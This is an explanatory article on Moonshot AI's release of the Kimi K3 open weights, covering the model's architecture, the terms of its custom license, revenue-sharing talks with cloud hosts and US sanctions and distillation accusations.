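# The release of Kimi K3's weights, license and technical report (July 27, 2026)

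## What Moonshot AI released and when

Kimi K3 is a large language model made by Moonshot AI, an artificial intelligence company in Beijing. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes images as well as text, and is meant mainly for long programming jobs and office research. Moonshot first offered it as an online service on July 16, 2026. On July 27 the company put the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone with enough hardware could then run a copy. No open-weight model known at the time was larger.

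K3 follows Kimi K2, a model with about one trillion parameters that Moonshot published in July 2025. Moonshot released K2 under the MIT license, a short, permissive software license, with one addition that required very large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2". Willison (2026) quotes the addition in full in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) lists later updates on September 4, 2025, January 27, 2026 (K2.5) and April 20, 2026 (K2.6).

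American companies adopted these models early. The coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and DoorDash used K2.6 for what its technology chief called "lower-level work", according to Fortune (2026). US export controls kept Chinese developers from getting the most advanced AI chips, and Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". It had to look for efficiency instead. K3 is still almost three times the size of K2, and the chip shortage became apparent within days of its launch.

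### From hosted service to download

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, through its website, its desktop and coding tools, and its API, which lets other programs call the model. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the full weights by July 27, with a technical report. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, written before the weights came out, reported that the company had not disclosed the number of parameters active per token, the training data and methods, or the license.

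Moonshot said K3 trailed two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat every other model it had tested. K3 also came within three points of the leader on the Intelligence Index of the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. That was unusually close for a model that anyone would soon be able to download. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports much weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics.

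On July 19 Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because requests in the 48 hours after launch had brought its cluster close to maximum capacity. It reserved its existing capacity for current subscribers, TechNode (2026) reported. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* connects this shortage with the coming release, since a model's maker benefits from outsiders' computing power once they can host the model. In a post dated July 27, the day of the release, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own prices.

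Some accounts give the publication date as July 26. roo (2026), a newsletter, puts it at about 7:30 p.m. US Eastern time and concludes that Moonshot beat its deadline by a day. That was about 7:30 a.m. on July 27 in Beijing, so both dates refer to the same event and Moonshot was on time. A time difference may also explain why Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) gives the launch date as July 17, while Moonshot's own post is dated July 16.

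Moonshot released the weights of a successor to K3, K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the main change to its attention design affects 24 of the 93 layers.

### How to read the specification

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens. Each token enters the model as a list of 7,168 numbers, which 93 layers alter in turn. After the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

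The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the layers use in this arithmetic. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. Anyone who has the weights and the fairly small amount of code that describes how the layers fit together has the whole working model.

K3 is a variant of the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information from one token to another. In ordinary attention, as codepointer explains, the layer turns each token's list into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. In the sentence "The bridge closed because it was unsafe", this can let the representation of "it" take in information from "bridge". Each K3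 layer runs 96 of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

Full attention needs more computation and memory as the text grows, because the millionth token is compared with a million keys, all of which must stay in memory. Moonshot therefore kept it in only 24 of the 93 layers. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, the company's own variant, whose memory use does not grow with the text.

The second part of a layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, a layer has many of these networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. Despite the name, nobody assigns an expert a subject, and all the experts are trained together with the rest of the model. The first of K3's 93 layers has a single ordinary feed-forward network. Each of the other 92 has 896 experts, 16 of which are used for any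 one token, plus two shared experts that process every token.

This design explains why K3 has two parameter counts, 2.8 trillion in total and 104 billion activated. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the dimensions needed to estimate both. Each expert has three 3,584-by-3,072 matrices, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that comes to 2.72 trillion, nearly the entire model. Each token uses only 16 of these experts per layer, or about 49 billion parameters across all 92 layers. Attention, the shared experts and the other parts that every token uses account for the remaining 55 billion or so activated parameters.

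Before the report appeared, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* had estimated 50 billion activated parameters. That figure equals the total parameter count multiplied by 16/896, which leaves out most of the parameters that run for every token. For anyone who wants to run the model, the total determines how much memory it takes up, while the activated count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

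K3's context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, is 1,048,576 tokens, or nearly 800,000 English words by the usual rule of thumb. The prompt and the model's output both count toward this limit.

The table compares K3 with its predecessor, K2. K2's context window and K3's exact parameter counts are from a comparison that arxiviq's *Kimi K3* takes from the new report. The other K2 figures are from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), and the other K3 figures are from the model card.

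| | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Activated parameters per token | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Layers without experts | 1 | 1 |
| Routed experts per layer | 384 | 896 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 16 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 2 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 96 |
| Numbers per token between layers | 7,168 | 7,168 |
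| Inner width of an expert | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Attention | Multi-head latent attention | 69 layers Kimi Delta Attention, 24 layers gated multi-head latent attention |
| Context window | 128K tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |

Moonshot made the model deeper and gave it far more experts, but kept the list of numbers passed between layers the same length. The number of activated parameters grew faster than the total, so processing a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as in K2, excluding the part of attention that depends on the length of the text. Moonshot says "overall scaling efficiency" improved about 2.5 times. This measures how much ability a given amount of training computation produces, so it does not mean that K3 is cheaper to run than K2.

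Other Chinese developers had been moving the other way. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the largest open-weight model before K3, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates only 49 billion. Moonshot argues in its report, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, that open developers have recently put most of their effort into what comes after the base model, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while base models stayed near one trillion parameters. Moonshot argues that if this continued, open models would grow more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. K3 is its attempt to advance both the base model and the work that follows it. The argument suits a company that had just built the largest open-weight model, but the size gap it describes was real.

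### What the release contains

The Hugging Face repository has 118 files, 96 of which hold the weights, about 1.56 terabytes in all. The other files include a configuration file with the model's dimensions, Python code that prepares text and images for the model, the license, and the model card, which gives specifications, test results and instructions for use.

The 47-page technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), covers the model's architecture, training, supporting systems and evaluation. It gives the activated parameter count, which Moonshot had withheld at launch, and is the main source on how the company built the model.

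Moonshot also published software from its own training and serving systems. The main pieces are FlashKDA, a set of fast GPU routines for Kimi Delta Attention; MoonEP, a library that spreads the experts over many GPUs and moves tokens between them; and AgentENV, which runs the isolated virtual machines in which the model practiced tasks during reinforcement learning. Diogenes's *Kimi K3* lists six such repositories under the open-source MIT or Apache 2.0 license, in an inventory last updated two days after the release. K3 wrote two of the six, a GPU compiler and a small chip design, which Moonshot presents as demonstrations.

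The material Moonshot withheld is harder to list. According to roo, it includes the training data, the training code and a full pipeline for reproducing the model. The published tools are useful parts of that code, but they do not form a program that could train K3 again. The report describes how Moonshot prepared its data, but outsiders cannot search the data itself for copyrighted books or for questions from the tests on which the company reports scores.

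The K3 repository contains only the finished model. With K2, Moonshot had also released the base model, saved before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers can still fine-tune K3 by training it further on their own examples, but they start from a model that already has Moonshot's choices about style and behavior built in. Researchers who want to know what the later training changed have no earlier version in the repository to compare it with.

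### Open-weight, not open source

K3 is an open-weight model, not an open-source one. "Open-weight" means only that people can download the weights, whatever the conditions. "Open source" comes from ordinary software, where it means that people can get the source, the form in which programmers write and change a program, and that the license lets anyone use, modify and share it for any purpose. People disagree about how to apply the first requirement to language models, since weights are the product of training and the nearest thing to a source is the data and code that produced them. Moonshot AI did not release most of that data and code with K3. K3 also fails the second, less disputed requirement, because its license sets special conditions for some large businesses.

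Moonshot has been fairly careful not to call K3 open source. Its model card describes K3 as "open-weight", and Willison, who calls K2's modified license "janky", credits the company for not claiming that the new one is open source. Moonshot's slogan, "the world's first open 3T-class model", is vaguer, and others have described K3 as open source. The Beijing Municipal Government did so in its announcement, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) also used the term and reported that the weights came under a modified MIT license. K2 had such a license, but the model page for K3 names a custom one, the Kimi K3 License. It covers the weights and the code in the model's own repository, but not the separately published tools.

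## What the Kimi K3 License permits and requires

The Kimi K3 License is about a page long. Moonshot AI adapted the permission paragraph of the MIT license to a language model and added two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million a year. A company with a very large product that runs on K3 must show the model's name in it. Everyone else can get the model for free and use, change and sell it, provided they obey the law and keep the license notice with any copies.

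### The permission

The license grants rights to "any person" who obtains a copy, whom Moonshot calls the Licensee, without requiring registration or payment. The Licensee may use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the "Software", all terms taken from the MIT license. Moonshot added terms that suit a model, allowing the Licensee to run, deploy, fine-tune and create derivative works. The MIT license doesn't mention fine-tuning, so a developer has to infer that "modify" includes training the weights further.

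The license also defines "Software" as weights, parameters, configuration files, inference and training code, and documentation. It covers whichever of these a person receives. Moonshot lists them to remove doubt, because MIT's wording suits computer programs and a file of 2.8 trillion numbers is not obviously a program.

Section 1 sets two conditions for all licensees. They must keep the copyright and permission notice in "all copies or substantial portions" of the Software, as under the MIT License, and their use must comply with applicable laws and regulations, a condition the MIT License does not include. The second condition makes obeying the law a term of the license, so a company that broke a privacy law while using K3 might also be in breach of its license from Moonshot. The license does not specify which jurisdictions' laws are "applicable", which matters when a Chinese model runs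 in an American or European data center.

There is no list of forbidden uses and no excluded country. Nor does the license forbid people to train other models on K3's output.

In Section 5, Moonshot disclaims all warranties and liability for the software and "any output and results therefrom". The MIT License's disclaimer covers only the software. If K3 reproduces someone's copyrighted code in a customer's program, the customer has no claim against Moonshot under this license. Moonshot claims no rights in the output, but the license does not settle who owns it.

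### Who needs an agreement with Moonshot

Under Section 2, a company needs an agreement only if it meets both a test of what it does and a test of how large it is.

This business is "Model as a Service" (MaaS), which Moonshot defines as giving a third party access to language model inference or fine-tuning in a way that leaves the third party "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The license's example is an API. An API customer writes the whole prompt, chooses settings such as how random the output is, and may supply examples for fine-tuning.

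The definition excludes end-user products in which the model's abilities are "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses", and the "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others". A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, as in a coding agent.

An accounting program with a button that summarizes invoices is clearly an embedded feature. A general chat app is harder to classify. Its users can type anything, which gives them a good deal of control over the inputs, but it is also an end-user product, and its chat window and hidden instructions may count as a harness. A coding tool that also sells API access to its model is not "solely" embedding it.

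The definition refers to language models in general, not just K3, so a cloud company that hosts only other developers' models still operates a MaaS business. If it is large enough, it needs an agreement even to use K3 in its own customer-support feature, while a software company of the same size with no hosting business would not. Moonshot may not have intended this, but it follows from the wording.

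The size test counts all revenue of the Licensee and its affiliates, from any source, "in total over any consecutive 12 months". A retailer with $500 million in sales and a hosting sideline that earns $200,000 would meet it. TMTPost's Chinese analysis *免费的代价* ("The price of free") describes the test as counting revenue from the MaaS business, but the license has no such restriction. Because affiliates count, a large group cannot stay under the threshold by putting its K3 service in a small subsidiary.

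The period can be "any consecutive 12 months", so it need not match a financial year. A company reaches the $20 million threshold if its revenue averages just under $1.7 million a month over that period. Read literally, the phrase also sets no time limit, so a company that once passed $20 million would still meet the threshold after its revenue fell.

The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and predicts that almost every cloud platform that resells models will exceed it. What the license requires of established hosts therefore depends on their type of business, and the threshold mainly protects start-ups.

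A company that meets both tests must have an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 or a derivative "for any commercial purpose", not just before it sells K3 as a service. The license gives no grace period to a start-up that grows past the limit while already serving customers. It sets no price and does not oblige Moonshot to offer terms. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article on Moonshot's revenue-sharing talks with American cloud companies, stresses that the $20 million threshold starts a negotiation and triggers no automatic fee.

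### When a product must show the name

Section 3 applies to any commercial product or service that uses K3 or a derivative and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Such a product must prominently display "Kimi K3" on its user interface.

The $20 million figure in Section 2 refers to a whole corporate group's annual revenue, while the same figure in Section 3 refers to one product's monthly revenue, which comes to $240 million a year. A company with $1 billion in annual sales could stay under Section 3's display limit if those sales were spread over enough products. All of a product's revenue counts, even when K3 powers only a minor feature.

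Moonshot does not define "prominently" or specify a size or position. A line on a settings page probably does not qualify. The rule also fits an app better than an API, which has no user interface beyond a dashboard and documentation.

The license for Kimi K2.5, the previous generation, also required large products to display "Kimi K2.5", as Willison records. Cursor launched its Composer 2 coding model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer intercepted the tool's network traffic and found the Kimi K2.5 name in a model identifier. A Cursor co-founder then acknowledged that leaving out the base model had been a mistake. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor might not have met the license's attribution terms.

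In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting firm Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Unlike K2.5's license, the K3 License has an exception for partners.

### The exemptions for internal use and partners

Section 4 lifts both the agreement requirement and the display requirement in two situations.

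Section 4(a) exempts internal use, which Moonshot defines as use that gives nobody outside the company the model, its outputs or access to its abilities. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "internal use" because it rules out sharing outputs. The exemption covers a bank's staff using K3 to search the bank's own records, but not using it to draft letters that the bank sends to customers.

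Losing the exemption makes no difference to most companies, because it does not create a duty by itself. The bank would still need to run a MaaS business or have a very large product before Section 2 or 3 affected it. The exemption matters most to companies that sell access to models. A large cloud company can download K3, test it on its own hardware and let its engineers write code with it without an agreement, as long as the results stay inside the company. Code it ships to customers would be an output available to third parties.

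Section 4(b) exempts any use of K3 "accessed through Moonshot AI's official products or certified inference partners". An app with 200 million users can therefore call K3 through Moonshot's API and leave the name out.

The license neither defines "certified" nor lists the partners. AI Beat (2026) reports that, for the earlier K2.6, a host earned certification by passing all six tests in a Moonshot verification tool, covering areas such as image handling, long outputs and tool calls. The K3 License does not mention that tool. Moonshot's developer site also shows a group of inference partners, according to Wallstreetcn, and Together AI (2026) announced a "strategic partnership" with Moonshot two days after the weights came out. "Certified" could therefore mean that a host has passed the tests, signed a contract or appeared on the site's list of partners. A company that relies on the exemption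 would be wise to get its host's status in writing.

A small, uncertified host may need no agreement because its revenue is below $20 million. Its customers cannot use the exemption in Section 4(b), but they may not need it, because a Licensee is someone who obtains a copy, and a customer who only sends requests to an API never receives one. On that reading, no API customer would need an exemption, so Moonshot's inclusion of one suggests it takes a broader view of who is bound.

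Anyone who uses K3 through a host is subject to that host's own contract. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) govern the company's consumer products. The data platform Databricks forbids customers to use Kimi models, or their output, to build or train anything that competes with them, and may suspend customers it reasonably suspects of breaking its terms. The K3 License contains neither rule, so a company that wants to train a competing model on K3's output has more freedom with its own copy than with one on Databricks.

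### How the clauses apply to particular businesses

Each company in the table is assumed to run its own copy of K3, except for the router, and to have no affiliates that change the result. The last column gives the result under K2's license, which had only the display rule.

| Case | Under the K3 License | Deciding clause | Under K2's license |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank uses K3 for internal work only | Free, with no display, whatever the bank's size | §4(a) | Free, with no display |
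| A consultancy gives clients reports that K3 helped write | No agreement, because clients do not control the model. Display only if the service passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month | §2 definition, §3 | Same display rule |
| A software firm embeds K3 in one feature of a product that earns $30 million a month | No agreement, but the product must display "Kimi K3" | §2(a), §3 | Must display "Kimi K2" |
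| A start-up with $5 million in annual revenue sells fine-tuning of K3 | This is MaaS, but the firm is too small to need an agreement | §2 revenue test | Free |
| A cloud firm with $25 million in annual revenue sells K3 through an API | Needs an agreement first | §2 | Free |
| The same cloud firm hosts only other models and uses K3 in its support chatbot | Needs an agreement first | §2, "any commercial purpose" | Free |
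| A router passes customers' requests to K3 hosts | No agreement, because relaying is not MaaS | §2(b) | Free below the display limits |
| A company ships a fine-tuned K3 for customers to run themselves | Allowed if the notice goes with it. The display and agreement rules apply as they do to K3 itself | Grant, §§1–3 | Allowed with the notice. Same display rule |

Small changes in the facts can reverse some of these answers. The consultancy stays outside MaaS as long as its own staff write the prompts. If it gives clients a portal where they enter prompts and adjust the model's settings, it starts to look like a host, and most sizable consultancies have more than $20 million in revenue. The software firm needs no label if the $30 million is its total from several products that each earn $20 million or less a month. It could also avoid the label by moving its feature to Moonshot's API.

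If a larger company buys the start-up, the buyer's revenue counts from the day the sale closes, and the start-up may need an agreement immediately. The revenue of an investor with a controlling stake might also count, depending on what "affiliates" means.

The web-hosting company Vercel runs one such router, called AI Gateway. According to Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers*, it offers K3 under a single model name and sends each request to one of several hosts, including Baseten and Fireworks, switching when one fails. Choosing a host automatically still seems to be relaying. A router that also ran its own copy of K3 at busy times would be hosting, and the word "mere" leaves some doubt about whether a router that rewrote its customers' prompts would still be relaying. Ordinarily, the duty to make an agreement falls on the host that runs the weights.

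Shipping a fine-tuned model to customers is probably not MaaS, because they receive a copy of the model rather than access to inference. Moonshot's conditions then apply directly to those customers. A cloud company with $25 million in revenue cannot avoid Section 2 by getting a fine-tuned K3 from someone else, because the section covers derivative works.

Section 4(b) is less clear about such models, because Section 4 mentions only the Software, while Sections 2 and 3 also mention its derivative works. The more natural reading is that the exemption covers a company that fine-tunes and serves K3 on a certified partner's servers, much as Cursor did with K2.5, since the fine-tuned model still consists largely of K3. The company loses the exemption if it moves the model to its own machines.

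### Compared with K2's license and plain MIT

The display rule in Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which came with K2, has the same limits of 100 million users and $20 million a month. Any cloud company could host K2 without contacting Moonshot. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licenses, classifies K2's license as "Permissive" in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*.

The main change in K3's license is the need for an agreement, which applies almost entirely to companies that run models for others. The new license is slightly looser in one respect, since a large product that gets K3 from Moonshot or a certified partner no longer has to display the name. These changes give big customers a reason to choose hosts that have a relationship with Moonshot.

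Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT license with no additions. Every company in the table could do the same things with GLM-5.2 without an agreement or a label, whatever its revenue, number of users or type of business. It would only have to keep the notice in copies it passed on. A company's lawyers can recognize the MIT license immediately, but they have to read the K3 License and then find out what the company's affiliates do.

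According to TMTPost, the license for MiniMax's M3 model also has a $20 million threshold but applies it to the annual revenue of the product or service concerned. Commercial users below that level must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send MiniMax a one-time notice. The K3 License therefore places fewer duties on a small start-up than the M3 license does, but more on a large company with a small hosting business.

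TMTPost attributes the difference between Zhipu and Moonshot to how they earn money. Zhipu made 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its own platform and API, so it gains when free copies make developers familiar with its models. A developer that depends on outside hosts has to charge them through the license. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the same article says the API brings in more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue. Moonshot's shortage of computing power probably explains more. Interconnected says the company almost certainly needs other hosts to meet demand, and the agreements let it earn something from customers it could not serve itself.

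### What the text leaves open

The K3 License does not specify a governing law or which courts would hear disputes. A dispute between Moonshot and an American host could begin in China or the United States, and they might first have to argue about which law determines the meaning of "affiliates". The standard MIT License does not specify these either, but the omission matters less because that license has few terms to dispute.

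The license also does not provide for termination. It does not specify what happens to a company that breaks a condition, or whether the company may fix the breach and continue using the model. But the permission is "subject to" the conditions, so a user who ignores them may have no permission at all. Recording Law's *What Model Is Cursor's Composer 2.0?* cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 decision in which a US federal appeals court held that the conditions of an open-source license can be enforced under copyright law. A copyright claim can bring stronger remedies than a claim for breach of contract, including a court order to stop. However, a copyright claim requires that copyright protect the weights, which is open to dispute because they are computed by a training process rather than written by a person.

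The license also gives Moonshot no right to audit, and it does not require hosts to report their revenue or product owners to report their number of users. Much of this information is private, particularly for privately held companies, so Moonshot would often have to rely on public clues or a company's honesty. A separate agreement can require reporting, but a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold will not have signed one.

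The license also does not specify whether revenue means gross or net, or how to count monthly users of a product that uses K3 for only some of them. It does not define "affiliates", which commercial contracts usually define by a percentage of ownership or by control. It is unclear whether a subsidiary counts as a "third party" when another subsidiary runs K3 for it. If it does, the internal-use exemption would end. Section 2 treats the corporate group as one entity when counting revenue, but Section 4 does not repeat this.

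The Kimi K3 License contains no express patent license. Neither does the MIT License, though some lawyers interpret its permission to "use" and "sell" as implying one. Apache 2.0, another common open-source license, grants patent rights explicitly.

The license permits distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's output, because it does not forbid it. But the license does not define "derivative work", so it is unclear whether a model distilled from K3 counts as one. If it does, Sections 2 and 3 apply to it too. A distilled model need not contain any of K3's weights, which is a good argument that it is not a derivative. A cloud company that planned to sell such a model would need to resolve this question before it started.

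The license also doesn't guarantee the terms of later models. Before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that they would come under "an open license", which could mean either plain MIT or a license with conditions like K3's. A company that upgrades has to check the new model's license separately.

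## Cloud agreements and legal exposure in the United States

Most businesses that want Kimi K3 outside Moonshot's service will have to rent it from a cloud host, because they don't own enough hardware to run it. Nearly all sizeable hosts, from Amazon Web Services to the younger companies that mainly rent out GPUs, which Interconnected calls "neoclouds", will need a separate agreement under the K3 License. A small firm could buy enough servers to run one copy of K3 and stay under the license's revenue limit, but a host with capacity for many customers rarely earns less than that limit.

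The agreements bring Moonshot money and computing capacity. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, according to Interconnected. Later models with open weights made the company known abroad, but other companies could host them and keep all the revenue. Alibaba has tried offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only on its own cloud, but Moonshot had too little computing power to do the same with K3.

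### Hosts and prices

Most of the seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter on July 27 matched Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Willison. At those prices, a coding agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $7.50, including $6 for input, before any discount for repeated input.

Hosts of the same free weights normally have a reason to undercut the developer. The prices matched, possibly because revenue-sharing terms left little room for discounts, or because GPUs were so scarce on release day that hosts didn't need to offer any. The agreements are private, so outsiders cannot confirm either explanation.

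TechNode's *Microsoft reportedly evaluates Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for Copilot* (2026) reported on July 23, four days before the weights came out, that Microsoft was testing whether K3 could take over some Copilot requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A week later, Azure customers could use K3 through Fireworks AI on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). If Fireworks runs the model there, Fireworks needs the agreement, and Microsoft may only be relaying requests. Microsoft would need its own agreement to host K3 itself.

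### The revenue-sharing talks

Moonshot was negotiating such agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google by August 26, when the Reuters report *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) was published. The report cites three people familiar with the talks, who said Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three companies' clouds, in line with the terms it had outlined to other large users. Moonshot did not respond to questions, and the cloud companies declined to comment.

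At the prices above, a 30% share would give Moonshot 90 cents per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The host would keep $2.10 and $10.50, and would have to pay for GPUs, electricity and staff out of that. Moonshot would have almost no costs on those sales, but it would still have to recover its training costs.

One of the sources told Reuters that, besides the split, the companies had not settled who would have access to data or how to audit token usage. An audit could count tokens without reading customers' prompts. Broader access to data would worry American customers more, but Reuters does not report what access either side wanted.

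Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, according to the same sources. The Chinese IT services company Chinasoft International announced a revenue-sharing agreement in July without disclosing the split. The talks with the three American companies were at an early stage, and none appears to have announced a deal by early December 2026. A deal would help Moonshot before its planned Hong Kong listing, because large clouds are the main route to business customers.

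### Why a contract makes restriction easier

Companies could host K2 without a contract with Moonshot. Interconnected argues that K3's license changes this, and that the revenue involved makes the model easier for US officials to restrict.

Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and an expert on export and transaction controls, considers it unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit merely using free model weights, since downloading them could count as an exempt transfer of information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, does not let the president restrict the import or export, "whether commercial or otherwise", of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok.

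A host with a revenue-sharing agreement is in a weaker position. It pays a Chinese company, reports its sales and may have continuing duties, which looks more like doing business than receiving information. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its main sanctions list, Americans could not lawfully carry out such a contract without government permission. Sanctions can also cover computing services. US sanctions on Russia already apply to certain cloud-based services, according to a Harvard Law Review essay on executive power.

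The Commerce Department could also use its rule on information and communications technology and services (the ICTS rule), which lets it block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries that it considers a national security risk. In 2024 the department used the rule to ban US sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky. The rule rests on Executive Order 13873, which applies to transactions involving property in which a foreign national has an interest, specifically including an interest in a contract to provide the technology. The government could argue that Moonshot's copyright in free weights is also such an interest, but a contract that pays Moonshot a share of every sale fits the order much more clearly.

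The K3 license would make sanctions on Moonshot more damaging to large hosts. If sanctions forced such a host to cancel its agreement with Moonshot, it would also lose permission to use K3 commercially, whereas a K2 host could keep using that model after a ban on payments. Moonshot might struggle to enforce its copyright in an American court while under sanctions, but few large cloud companies would want to depend on that.

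Adding Moonshot to the Commerce Department's Entity List would affect the hosts less. Exporters need a license to send American goods, software and technology to companies on the list. That could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips, but the listing does not generally forbid Americans to buy from those companies. Zhipu was on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face's own systems in July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it a "puzzling idea" to use export controls against what American companies buy or use.

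A host could respond to the regulability argument that paying for information does not turn it into a service. IEEPA's exemption covers commercial imports as well as free ones, so the host could argue that it has bought a finished file, much as a cinema licenses a foreign film. This argument would be fairly strong for a one-time fee but weaker for an agreement with audits, technical support and a continuing share of sales. The exemption also limits the ICTS rule, because the executive order behind that rule relies on IEEPA.

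Others doubt that a ban would work. The Atlantic Council published commentary questioning how it would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to one that an American start-up had improved and someone later hosted in Europe. In the newsletter article *banning what beats us*, polispandit recalls that the US government retreated from controls on encryption software in the 1990s after a court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Weights are harder to defend as speech, because people do not write or read them as they do source code.

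These objections mainly help companies that run their own copies. A contract gives the government no new power over a bank that runs K3 on its own machines, or a host too small to need an agreement. But if few customers can afford to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, as the analysts cited by Reuters believe, pressure on a few large hosts would cut off most American users even if the weights remained available to download.

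The US government had already shown how quickly hosted access can end. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge against such a cutoff, but consider that hedge more politically exposed than people commonly assume. Their caution is fair for a company that gets K3 from an American host. A downloaded copy is safer, if the company can afford to run it.

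### The accusations against Moonshot

Within a week of K3's launch, senior US officials gave reasons for restricting Moonshot. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and an Entity List entry, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). He wrote, "Open source is not open season on American IP." The next day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. He wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which let it "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

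Moonshot rejected the suggestion that distillation explained K3's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, Reuters reported. That explanation doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can design a new architecture and also train it on another model's output.

The timing counts against the specific charge about Fable, since it makes a large contribution to K3 unlikely. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to general use on June 9, about five weeks before K3's launch, and disabled it for part of that period because of the June licensing order. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Moonshot could not have trained a model of K3's size from scratch on Fable's output in that time. It could still have used some of that output late in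 training, when a relatively small set of good examples can change how a model behaves.

In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused Moonshot and five other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies used proxies, resellers and shared subscriptions to get around geographic limits and hide their activity, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory also lists the American models that each company targeted, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

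The longer period makes this charge more plausible than the one about Fable alone. But the advisory's summary links DeepSeek's campaigns to its R1 and V3 models and Alibaba's to the Qwen family, while its accusation of distillation against Moonshot is general and does not mention K3. The American companies' account records and K3's training data would help in checking the charge, but Moonshot has not released the data. The public evidence so far is an official finding that Moonshot distilled American models, and it does not establish how much that distillation contributed to K3.

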